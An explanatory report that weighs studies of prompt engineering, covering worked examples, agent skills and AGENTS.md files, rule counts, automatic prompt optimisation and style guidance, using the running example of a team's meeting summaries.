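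Examples thus helped some models that had been set up badly. It is still unclear whether they help the same models in a normal chat format with the recommended sampling settings. Ge and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's researchers had warned that examples might make reasoning models perform worse.

They also recommend using a single example, which gave the best or joint best AIME score in all four models they tested this on. R1-32B solved 17 of the 30 problems with one example, 9 with three and 13 with five. The test used few problems and apparently only one set of examples, so the pattern may just mean that the first example was a good one.

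**Harder test questions.** In Albright and colleagues' game, two teams take five shots each. The model must identify the winner from a commentary, sometimes under a changed rule such as a point for every miss. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% without examples to 81.8% with three.

The two conditions used different questions. Albright and colleagues tested the prompts with examples on questions from the half that models had answered worst without examples. If all the models answered the same questions, the error rate in that half could be at most twice the overall rate of 5.4%. Harder questions would then explain up to 5.4 of the 12.8 points lost, leaving at least 7.4 unexplained.

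The reasoning models provide better evidence of a real loss, because both had answered every question correctly without examples. With examples, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. But averaged over all seven sets of rules, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 mini changed by less than half a percentage point.

Gemma 2 27B did worst, falling from 48% to 7% when misses earned the points. About a quarter of random shoot-outs end in a tie under either rule, so a model that wrongly counted hits would still get roughly 25% right. Misunderstanding the rule therefore can't easily explain the 7%. Perhaps the model often left out the curly brackets or answered the wrong one of the four questions in its prompt. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether it did.

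**The style of the examples.** *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared examples from the GSM8K training set with examples the model itself had written, using only those of the model's solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over ten runs. When the prompt had examples, the answer was extracted with a follow-up request to the model.

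| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight data-set examples | Eight of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 82.0% |

The model itself wrote the examples in the last column when prompted with the same "step by step" phrase. Data-set examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 11 points, but its own examples caused no such drop. The researchers think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. Llama gained 12.5 points from data-set examples, but slightly more from the short phrase.

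The results therefore differ mostly because the studies compared examples against different prompts. Examples help a lot when they fix a problem that would otherwise make the model answer badly, such as an unclear format, missing working steps or endless repetition. If a complete request already fixes the problem, examples add little, and their style can make the answers worse. All of these tests have short, checkable answers, and none of the three disputed studies covers the newest models, so they don't show how much examples help with a task like Dana's summaries.

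### Choosing the examples

The developers' documentation recommends examples mainly to control the form of the output. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer "format, tone, and structure", and says that a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. It advises making them relevant and varied, and marking them with tags to distinguish them from instructions.

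Anthropic used to make stronger claims about examples. In an earlier guide, it recommended three to five and wrote "More examples = better performance". A later version kept that range, but the current text gives no number.

OpenAI puts less emphasis on examples. Its guide *Using GPT-6.2* relies on written instructions and gives no advice about sample outputs in text, although it suggests a reference image for visual design. OpenAI's more general guide, *Prompting*, recommends putting examples in a compact block in the user's message. For reasoning models, OpenAI advised in early 2025 trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the results fell short, according to Analytics Vidhya's *6 Insights from OpenAI's Prompting Guide for Reasoning Models* (2025).

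None of this advice comes with measurements that a team could apply to its own task. A team can choose examples as follows:

1. Set the held-out tasks aside, then take candidate examples only from the development tasks.
2. Remove candidates that overlap with held-out tasks, such as another version of the same transcript. Search for long shared phrases, and read the closest matches.
3. Choose examples that cover every label, short and long inputs, and at least one awkward case. Vary anything the model shouldn't copy.
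4. Compare two sources: outputs that people wrote or corrected, and good outputs from the model itself.
5. Try none, one, three and eight examples on the development tasks, with several random selections of each size.
6. Run the best selection in about five different orders, and avoid long runs of the same label.
7. Fix the selection and the order, then run the held-out tasks.

Overlap between the worked examples and the held-out tasks can produce a false gain. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 60% of tasks, but 10 of the 100 held-out tasks are near copies of an example and it gets all 10 right. The score rises by about 4 points, even though the model is no better at new tasks.

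When meetings belong to a series, an example should never come from a later meeting than the one being summarised. Last week's summary may reveal the launch date discussed this week, but the team can use it in the test if the summary will be available in practice.

Testing several sets of examples at each size separates the effect of the number of examples from the luck of including a good one. The best number may well be small. Min and colleagues saw clear gains from four examples and little further improvement beyond eight. Pushkin and colleagues found that going from one data-set example to 16 changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 points when they used a follow-up request to extract the answers.

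If the order of the examples changes the score a lot, the team should report the average over orders and check whether the labels are imbalanced. Reporting the best order's development score would overstate the gain, just as reporting the score of the best of ten drafts would.

### Telling a better format from better answers

Examples can raise a score simply by making answers easier for a program to read. Pushkin and colleagues showed this by scoring the same outputs in two ways. The first method accepted an answer only if the model wrote it after four hash signs, as the data set does. The second asked the model to state its final answer as a number. They also tested prompts that both described the required format and showed it. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

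| Examples | No description, strict scoring | No description, answer extracted | With description, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 82.5% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 81.1% |

The middle column shows that the model's maths got slightly worse between one example and 16, even though its strict score rose by 78 points. When the prompt described the format, the model needed only one example to reach the strict score that otherwise took 16. But the description also lowered the extracted score with one example from 86.9% to 83.4%, so the required format may have led the model to get a few more answers wrong.

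A team can run a similar test on its own task by comparing the examples with a plain description of the same format. Someone lists every visible feature of the examples, including the order of sections, the labels, the length and the level of detail. A colleague who hasn't seen the examples then formats a summary using only the description. If the summary looks different from the examples, the description is incomplete.

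The team then runs four prompts on the same held-out tasks and scores each output twice. One score requires the correct layout, and the other ignores it. Suppose 100 meetings give these results, which are invented:

| Prompt | Decisions right, any layout | Decisions right and layout right |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 72% | 31% |
| With description | 73% | 69% |
| With three examples | 74% | 70% |
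| With both | 74% | 73% |

The examples raise the stricter score by 39 points, but the description alone raises it by 38. Neither clearly affects whether the decisions are right. The gain is therefore almost entirely in format, and the team can replace three long transcripts with a few lines of description. CodePromptEval showed a similar overlap between the benefits of sample outputs and those of a function's signature.

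Suppose instead that the examples had raised the first column to 88% while the description left it at 73%. The examples would then be conveying something besides layout, such as the meaning of "parked" or the habit of checking for reversed decisions. The team should look for it in the tasks that only the examples got right, state it in a sentence, add that sentence to the description, and rerun the test. If the description then scores as well as the examples, the sentence can replace them, much as "Let's think step by step" could for Llama 3.1 8B. If it still scores lower, the examples are worth keeping, even if nobody can identify what the model learns from them.

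## Testing written guidelines and procedures

A guideline states a rule that the model would have to infer from a worked example. Much of the recent evidence on guidelines comes from tests of agents, because companies now write long procedures for them and a program can often check their work. The results differ widely. Procedures written by experts raised pass rates by almost 17 percentage points in one large test, while files describing a code repository made little or no difference in another.

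### Expert-written procedures

*SkillsBench* tests skills, which are folders that each have a main document of instructions and may also contain scripts, templates and reference material. The task doesn't mention the skills, so the agent has to find them and decide whether to use them. In the latest version, 18 combinations of model and harness attempted 87 tasks three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. An output passes only if it satisfies every automatic test for the task.

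Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1. Strong models could still benefit. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, although Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points from a baseline of 45.7%.

| Domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
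|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | +28.8 pp |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | +24.1 pp |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | +18.9 pp |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | +15.7 pp |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | +14.2 pp |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | +12.6 pp |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | +11.6 pp |
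| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | +9.7 pp |

A few tasks account for much of the improvement. The ten with the largest gains improved by 67.0 pp on average and contributed 7.7 pp of the overall 16.6 pp gain. In one, the agent must identify flood risks from river flow records. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. The skill specified the distribution that US government hydrologists use and the function calls for fitting it, and 68.5% of runs passed when agents had it.

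The average gain of 16.6 pp is probably larger than a typical company would see. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The benchmark's skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills.

The experiment also had no equal-length control, as *SkillsBench* acknowledges, so some of the gain could come from having more text of any kind. That seems unlikely for tasks like the flood analysis, where the skill contained the method the agents had failed to choose, but it is harder to rule out for the smaller gains.

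### Tasks that got worse

Average pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. After reading logs from some of these tasks, the researchers describe three ways in which a skill can do harm:

- It prescribes a heavy procedure where a simpler one would work. In a task on adaptive cruise control, the skill steered agents towards a more elaborate optimisation method.
- It replaces a better approach that the model would have used by default. This happened in a task on scheduling exams.
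- It sends the agent to a tool or format that the agent can't debug. One such task was to write a rule for detecting stolen data in network traffic.

The evidence that the skills did harm is weak, though these explanations are plausible. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 pp, amounts to four runs, and several others amount to one to three. Differences that small could easily be chance, and with 87 tasks, some scores would likely drop even if no skill did harm.

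The remedy takes little work in any case. *SkillsBench* recommends stating when a procedure applies and giving a simpler fallback. For example, a manual for meeting summaries could add the condition "If the group changed its mind about anything" to the instruction "build a table of every decision and its history".

### Short and long documents

*SkillsBench* reports that short, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. It groups the tasks by the total length of their skill documents.

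| Length of documents | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | +19.0 pp |
| Standard | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | +21.5 pp |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | +14.5 pp |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | +0.7 pp |

Gains followed a similar pattern by number of skills. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 percentage points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1.

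These comparisons are between different tasks, and nobody shortened a long skill and reran the same task. Tasks that need long documents may be ones where documents help less. The near-zero gain for comprehensive documents is also based on only five tasks. The published settings limit the agent's context to 8,000 tokens, far less than modern models can usually read, and drop the oldest turns beyond that, which would put long documents at a disadvantage. The finding is a good reason to test a shorter version of a manual, but it can't show that it will do better.

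In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement of a skill in a more controlled way. They rewrote the skills for 82 of the *SkillsBench* tasks both as a single document and as a short main document that pointed to supporting files, with checks that both versions contained the same knowledge. With the supporting files, agents opened 3.85 different parts of the skill per run instead of 1.18, and passed 17 more of 410 runs, a gain of 4.1 pp. The standard error of the gain could be as high as 3.5 pp, so the change in agents' behaviour is much better established than the gain itself. Supporting files worked less well when success depended on exact output conventions or numerical thresholds. It is probably safer to put such details in the main document, where the agent can't miss them.

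### Files that describe a code repository

Software teams often write a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load when they start work. It typically describes the repository's layout, the commands for running tests, and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and companies that sell coding agents recommend writing one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They built 138 new tasks from real changes to 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular repositories without one. They ran four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task once with no file and once with a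 file that a model had written using the agent's recommended command. It also attempted each new task once with the developers' file.

| File | Tasks | Change in tasks solved | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 pp | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2 pp | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4 pp | 0.21 | +19% |

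None of these changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 6 pp, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one as large as in *SkillsBench*. The developers' files did perform significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038). The costs are averages over the four agents, and the increase varied a lot between agents. With the developers' files, cost rose by 6% for GPT-5.1 mini and by 42% for GPT-5.2.

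The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But they took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with a description of the repository's layout as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it kept reopening the AGENTS.md file, which was already in its prompt.

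The tests checked only whether the code worked, but these files have other purposes too. If a team's file specifies a naming scheme, for example, following it doesn't change the agent's score. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied information that a developer's usual one-line request would leave out. They conclude that the files are useful for unusual coding practices and should contain only instructions that the repository doesn't already provide.

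A smaller experiment from July 2026 reached a similar result with newer models. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17. In 288 scored runs, the agents worked with no context file, with the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, or with reference pages they could open when needed.

| Agent | No file | Full file | Reference pages |
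|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a true effect of 30 percentage points almost half the time. Khatri's analysis of runs that failed only a few tests is more useful. In one, the agent built the feature but introduced a bug. In another, it refreshed a login token after a failure instead of before the token expired. Khatri found no failure that could be explained by the agent lacking a fact about the repository. When Khatri reran two of the tasks, the AGENTS.md file didn't turn a failing task into a passing one for either agent.

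One line in one file did seem to help, a warning that the repository's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per task on average and took 2,689 seconds. With the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, it ran the suite 2.44 times and took 2,066 seconds. This comes from only five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned, but it is easy to see why a warning about a slow test suite would lead to fewer runs.

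### What the model can find for itself

These results make sense if a guideline helps mainly when it supplies something the model would not have found or chosen without it. An agent can list a repository's folders with one command, so describing them helps very little. A note that the tests take 20 minutes is more useful, because the agent could otherwise learn this only by waiting for them to finish. In the flood task, the agent could not tell from the river data which method the tests expected.

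A skill can help as much by telling a model which method to choose as by teaching it a method it doesn't know. The flood distribution is a standard textbook method, so the stronger models had probably read about it in training. The skill told them to use it instead of the alternatives. Although the skill seems to supply new knowledge, it helped partly by specifying the method and partly by eliciting what the models probably already knew. *SkillsBench* similarly describes the most useful skills as those that contain working scripts, name the right data source, or state the exact format that the tests inspect.

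How the researchers chose tasks also contributes to the contrast. *SkillsBench* selected tasks that skills make easier, while Gloaguen and colleagues used whatever suitable changes developers had made to the 12 repositories. Even among software tasks, *SkillsBench* found a gain of 11.6 percentage points, and we can't tell how much of that would remain without the selection. A direct test would use one set of tasks, sort the lines of guidance by whether the agent could find the same information in its working files, and remove each group separately.

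A team can do a rough version of this with its own manual. Here are four invented lines from a manual for meeting summaries.

| Line | Would the model know or do this anyway? | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|
| "Parked" means cancelled for the year | No | Yes |
| Put Dana's tasks straight after the decisions | No, because it is Dana's preference | Yes |
| Each transcript starts with a list of people present | Yes, it can see the list | Probably not |
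| Read the whole transcript before you write | Yes, the transcript is in the prompt | Probably not |

The answers in the middle column are guesses until someone checks them against the bare model's outputs. Yang and colleagues found that models often meet ordinary requirements without being told to, which suggests that many lines in a typical manual belong in the last two rows.

### General rules and checklists for single requests

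Guidance might matter more for a model that answers a single request than for an agent, because an agent can look things up and the model has only its training and the prompt. The available studies are small, and they mainly show that results depend a lot on what the guidance says about the form of the answer.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five prompts on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models from 2024. Prompt A had the task and a minimal system prompt. Prompt B added a short reminder to follow instructions. Prompt C instead added generic rules after the task, and prompt D used a full "improved" system prompt. Prompt E added general guidance to keep to the task's own format and sources.

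The three kinds of task were extracting data as JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. Simple programs checked the answers. The table gives the number of cases out of 30 that passed every check.

| Prompt | Llama: data | Llama: documents | Llama: format | Qwen: data | Qwen: documents | Qwen: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minimal | 0 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 26 | 20 |
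| B: short instruction | 0 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| C: generic rules | 2 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 17 |
| D: full system prompt | 28 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| E: compatible guidance | 29 | 16 | 24 | 25 | 21 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's score on data extraction from 4 to 22 and lowered its score on document questions from 26 to 9. Both changes are too large to be due to chance, but smaller ones, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, may well be.

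The large gains in data extraction come from a weak baseline. With the minimal prompt, the models often wrapped the JSON in Markdown or added an explanation, and the program rejected the whole answer. Adding "return only JSON" to the minimal prompt might have produced as large a gain. The loss on document questions is also hard to interpret, because the program looked for citation markers and expected words. Qwen may have started giving wrong answers, or correct answers without the markers.

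Even so, the experiment shows a risk for any company that uses one system prompt for several tasks. A team that tested the generic rules only on data extraction would have adopted them and made the answers to document questions worse. Each task needs its own test cases, and the team needs to run them all whenever the shared prompt changes.

Checklists for writing requests look much better, but they were tested against a weaker baseline. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for a summary, a plan, an explanation and some code. The raw requests were very vague, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" and "Generate code for user input." The checklist version added a role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer. In the third version, the model asked one to three questions before it answered.

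| Request | Average score out of 8 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 962 |
| With checklist | 7.50 | 683 |
| With clarifying questions | 6.67 | 937 |

The largest gain was in coding, from 4.67 to 7.83. This is unsurprising, because the prompt "Generate code for user input" left out what the code should do. The checklist turns a careless request into one with roughly the minimum detail needed, so the study measures the value of specifying the task.

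The scores also need caution because one person ran and scored all the outputs from each chatbot, apparently knowing which request had produced them. The averages imply only 24 outputs for each kind of request. Ghosh didn't test the parts of the checklist separately, so the role may have added nothing, as in the experiments on expert roles. Still, the results show that a longer request can reduce total token use by making the answer shorter.

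### How many rules a model can follow

Teams tend to add a rule after each mistake and seldom delete one, so manuals grow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how compliance changes as rules accumulate, giving five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules covered things a program can check, such as word counts, required and forbidden words, and the exact opening of the text. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them.

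A model could score zero with 80 rules and still follow the great majority of them, because the chance of a perfect answer falls quickly as the number of rules grows. If a model follows each rule 94% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is 54% with 10 rules, 29% with 20 and 0.7% with 80. Each model wrote 160 answers at each number of rules, so a model like this would write about one perfect answer with 80 rules on average, and none would be unsurprising. The share of rules followed and a list of the rules broken most often are more informative than the number of perfect answers.

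The layout of the rules made little difference to how often models gave perfect answers. Eliav wrote the rules as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and the share of perfect answers reached zero by 80 rules in all four. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed compliance more than layout did in most models, raising it in two models and lowering it in two others.

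Other tests find failures with far fewer instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop in compliance for nearly all the models it tested once a prompt has more than 15 constraints. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gives an example of a response that silently broke four of eight instructions. It also tests a remedy in which a program rewrites the instructions once and reuses the new version for every request. This helped smaller models and was unnecessary for the strongest ones.

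Models also follow rules less reliably as conversations get longer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), an overview of such studies, reports that accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In many cases, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%.

A team with a long manual should therefore cut every rule that the model follows without it. The team can move rules that a program can enforce, such as a word limit, to an automatic check that sends failing output back for correction. If dozens of rules remain, the team can repeat the few most important ones at the end of the manual and test whether this helps with its own model.

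### Guidelines that models write for themselves

Having a model write its own guidelines would save experts' time. *SkillsBench* tested this by having three agents write their own skills for each task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
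| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs whose logs the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills it had written. Skills that an agent ignores can't lower its score by 11 pp, so much of the loss must come from something else in the set-up. Missing runs may account for up to 3 pp with Gemini. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skills and did the task in the same sandbox, and in at least one case writing the skills used up the run before the agent produced a solution.

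Some of the harm did come from bad content. For a task on a 3D scan, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and built in a conversion factor of 1,000. The later session ran the script without checking it and got the mass wrong by that factor. The experts' skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was ambiguous. The case still shows that when a guess is written into a guideline, the next session can treat it as fact.

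Studies with different set-ups found smaller losses or none. Huang's comparison with skills written by Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no reliable gain or loss, and the model-written AGENTS.md files had no reliable effect either. Having a stronger model write those files raised weaker agents' scores by about 2% on SWE-bench Lite but lowered them by about 3% on the new tasks.

When a model writes guidance without new information, it can only restate what is already in its training or context. That may help it organise its work, but the guidance can't explain what "parked" means in Dana's team. The model needs feedback on its mistakes to learn that.

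### How an optimiser writes guidelines

Automatic prompt optimisation provides that feedback. A program runs the model on tasks with known answers, and a language model uses the results to revise the prompt. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, describe a method that is simple enough for a team to follow by hand. It has four steps:

1. **Collect errors.** Run the current prompt several times on a set of development tasks. Keep each failed attempt, along with the correct answer.
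2. **Sort them.** Give the failures to a second model in batches. For each one, the model finds where the reasoning first went wrong, explains why, and assigns the failure to a category. It reuses existing categories where it can.
3. **Choose the common ones.** Discard any category that comes from a single task, then keep those with the most failures.
4. **Write guidance.** For each remaining category, the second model writes a description, some advice, and an example of a wrong and a right approach. The program adds all of this to the original prompt.

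To illustrate how the method would sort unacceptable summaries, suppose Dana's team runs its prompt ten times on each of 60 development meetings, and 70 of the 600 summaries are unacceptable.

| Category | Failed summaries | Meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a decision that the group later reversed | 28 | 9 | Write guidance |
| Leaves out the deadline for one of Dana's tasks | 19 | 7 | Write guidance |
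| Treats "parked" as postponed | 15 | 5 | Write guidance |
| Confuses two people called Sam | 8 | 1 | Discard |

The confusion between the two Sams happened in only one meeting, so a rule about it would probably not help with other meetings. An optimiser can do more than a model that writes guidelines unaided, because it sees the correct summaries. For example, it can use them to work out what the "parked" category means and write that down.

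Singh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to improve prompts for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, starting from an instruction to think step by step. They tested the improved prompts on separate questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and compared their method with two other optimisers, *GEPA* (2025) and MIPROv2. GEPA has a model reflect on sample runs, propose changes to the prompt and test them, then combines lessons from prompts that do well on different tasks. MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples.

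| Prompt | Average accuracy | Tokens spent on optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 66.1% | None |
| MIPROv2 | 67.2% | 10.5 million |
| *GEPA* | 67.7% | 6.5 million |
| Error taxonomy | 69.1% | 2.3 million |

The error taxonomy raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The gain was largest on a formal logic test, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.3%. On the AIME mathematics competition, the gain was 2 points, less than one of the 30 problems. The guidance for AIME fills ten blocks, with advice such as double-checking every algebraic step. A model that already checks its work would gain little from such advice, so a team should repeat the comparison on a current reasoning model before paying for the extra text in every request.

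Rankings of optimisers depend on the conditions. *GEPA* reports beating MIPROv2 by 12% on the 2025 AIME problems, but Singh and colleagues found a difference of 1.4 points on the same year's competition.

### Optimised and human-written skills

In October 2026, an optimiser beat human experts on tasks from *SkillsBench*. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness on 83 of the tasks, running each five times.

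| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the model just before the task | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| Optimised with *SkillEvolver* | 54.5% |
| Written by human experts | 56.4% |
| Optimised with *Skill∞* | 60.7% |

The ranking fits the argument about feedback. Agents did about as well with skills that a model wrote without scored trials as with no skills, while both optimisers, which revise a skill based on how agents use it, added at least 9 percentage points. *SkillEvolver* (2026) gives each draft to separate agents that see only the skill and the task, then revises the draft according to what they do. In *Skill∞*, an agent diagnoses failed runs, writes up to four new versions of the skill and has an independent reviewer check each one. The agent follows a written procedure for improving skills, which it had earlier improved by the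 same method. With the original procedure, the pass rate was 55.9%, slightly below the experts' result.

The lead over the experts is less general than the totals suggest.

| Domain | Tasks | Expert-written | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media | 9 | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
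| Natural science | 14 | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |

The optimised skills lead by 4.3 points, of which the five mathematics tasks contribute 3.1. The experts' skills did better in science, finance and cybersecurity, perhaps because these fields depend more on professional knowledge that is hard to discover by trial and error. The optimised skills also led by 5.3 points with the older model GPT-5.6 Luna and by 3.6 points in another harness, so their lead is probably not specific to one configuration.

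The optimiser and the human experts worked under different rules, however. The optimiser could read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks. *SkillsBench* required people to write skills for a whole class of problems, and rejected any that contained details of a particular solution. One optimised skill, for exporting parts of a 3D scene, includes a script that the optimiser wrote after it compared a failed output with the training task's reference code. Experts might also have written better skills if they could have studied the same failures and tests. Tao and colleagues also count any positive score as a pass, while *SkillsBench* requires an output to satisfy every test, so their pass rates aren't directly comparable with the 33.9% and 50.5%.

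Optimising one skill took about 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens. The provider could reuse most of the input tokens from a cache at a lower price. Optimisation may well cost less than an expert's time, but it requires tasks that a program can score. A team without such tasks can still sort the model's failures by hand. Tao and colleagues started each optimised skill from a generic template. A natural next experiment would start from the experts' version and test whether the optimiser can keep their advantage in science, finance and cybersecurity.

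## Testing style guidance for prose

Style guides are harder to test than procedures because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a summary reads well. Tests also need to measure compliance with the rules, quality for the reader and resemblance to the writer separately, since a model can succeed at one and fail at another. Suppose Dana's team adopts a guide that bans bullet points and includes three of the teammate's old emails, so that the summaries will sound like the teammate. The model might follow the ban but bury Dana's tasks in a long paragraph, or it might write an excellent summary that sounds nothing like the emails.

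### Rules about formatting and punctuation

Rules against visible formatting work on almost all models. Freeburg also told the twelve models in the essay test to write only in flowing paragraphs and use no Markdown, headings, bullets, bold text or lists. Eleven produced none of this formatting, and Claude Haiku 3.5 went from 5.36 formatting features per 1,000 words to 0.9.

That instruction didn't mention em dashes, so Freeburg ran four models again with an extra sentence forbidding them. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

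| Rule | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes when told only to avoid Markdown, so a rule can change features it doesn't name. GPT-4.1 still used nearly four per essay after an outright ban, and in 5,000-word essays it used 6.97 per 1,000 words. The newer GPT-5.4 used none under the ban, but it used few without it.

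These counts measure only compliance, because nobody rated the essays. GPT-4.1's 3.86 is close to the 3.23 average in Freeburg's human essays, so a reader might not mind what remains. A company that needs a strict ban can enforce it with an automatic check.

Bans on particular words fail most often when the word is the obvious choice. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. If P₀ is the probability of that word without the ban, the chance of a violation is roughly

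P(violation) = logistic(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The model broke the rule in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. In 27% of the failed cases, the ban had made the word more likely. The test covered only one small model, and failures should be rarer in ordinary prose, where a model can rephrase a sentence. Still, giving the wanted term in a style guide may be safer than listing the unwanted ones. Rana suggests not mentioning the forbidden word but didn't test the alternative wordings.

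### Keeping a writer's regional English

Some style rules ask the model to leave something alone, such as a regional expression. A model asked to polish a message in Indian English, for example, will often replace "Kindly do the needful" with "Please complete the task". *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens by having five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights rewrite 1,490 texts, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, and counting how many of 108 regional expressions disappeared.

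| Instruction | Average erasure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Make the text more professional and grammatically correct | 11.6% | |
| Improve clarity and grammar | 9.3% | −19% |
| Improve clarity and grammar, preserving cultural voice and regional expressions | 8.2% | −29% |

The 29% reduction compares the last prompt with the first, which asked for a "more professional" text. Dropping that request accounts for about two thirds of the reduction. The instruction to preserve regional expressions lowered erasure by 12% compared with the otherwise similar prompt in the middle row, which is the better estimate of the instruction's own effect.

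The averages also make erasure look rarer than it was. The researchers counted 3,120 regional expressions, of which the model removed 1,657, or 53%, under the "professional" prompt. The 11.6% average is apparently lower because it includes the many texts that had no such expressions to lose. This shouldn't affect the relative changes much, since every prompt used the same texts, but it means the model probably still erased well over a third of the expressions under the preservation instruction.

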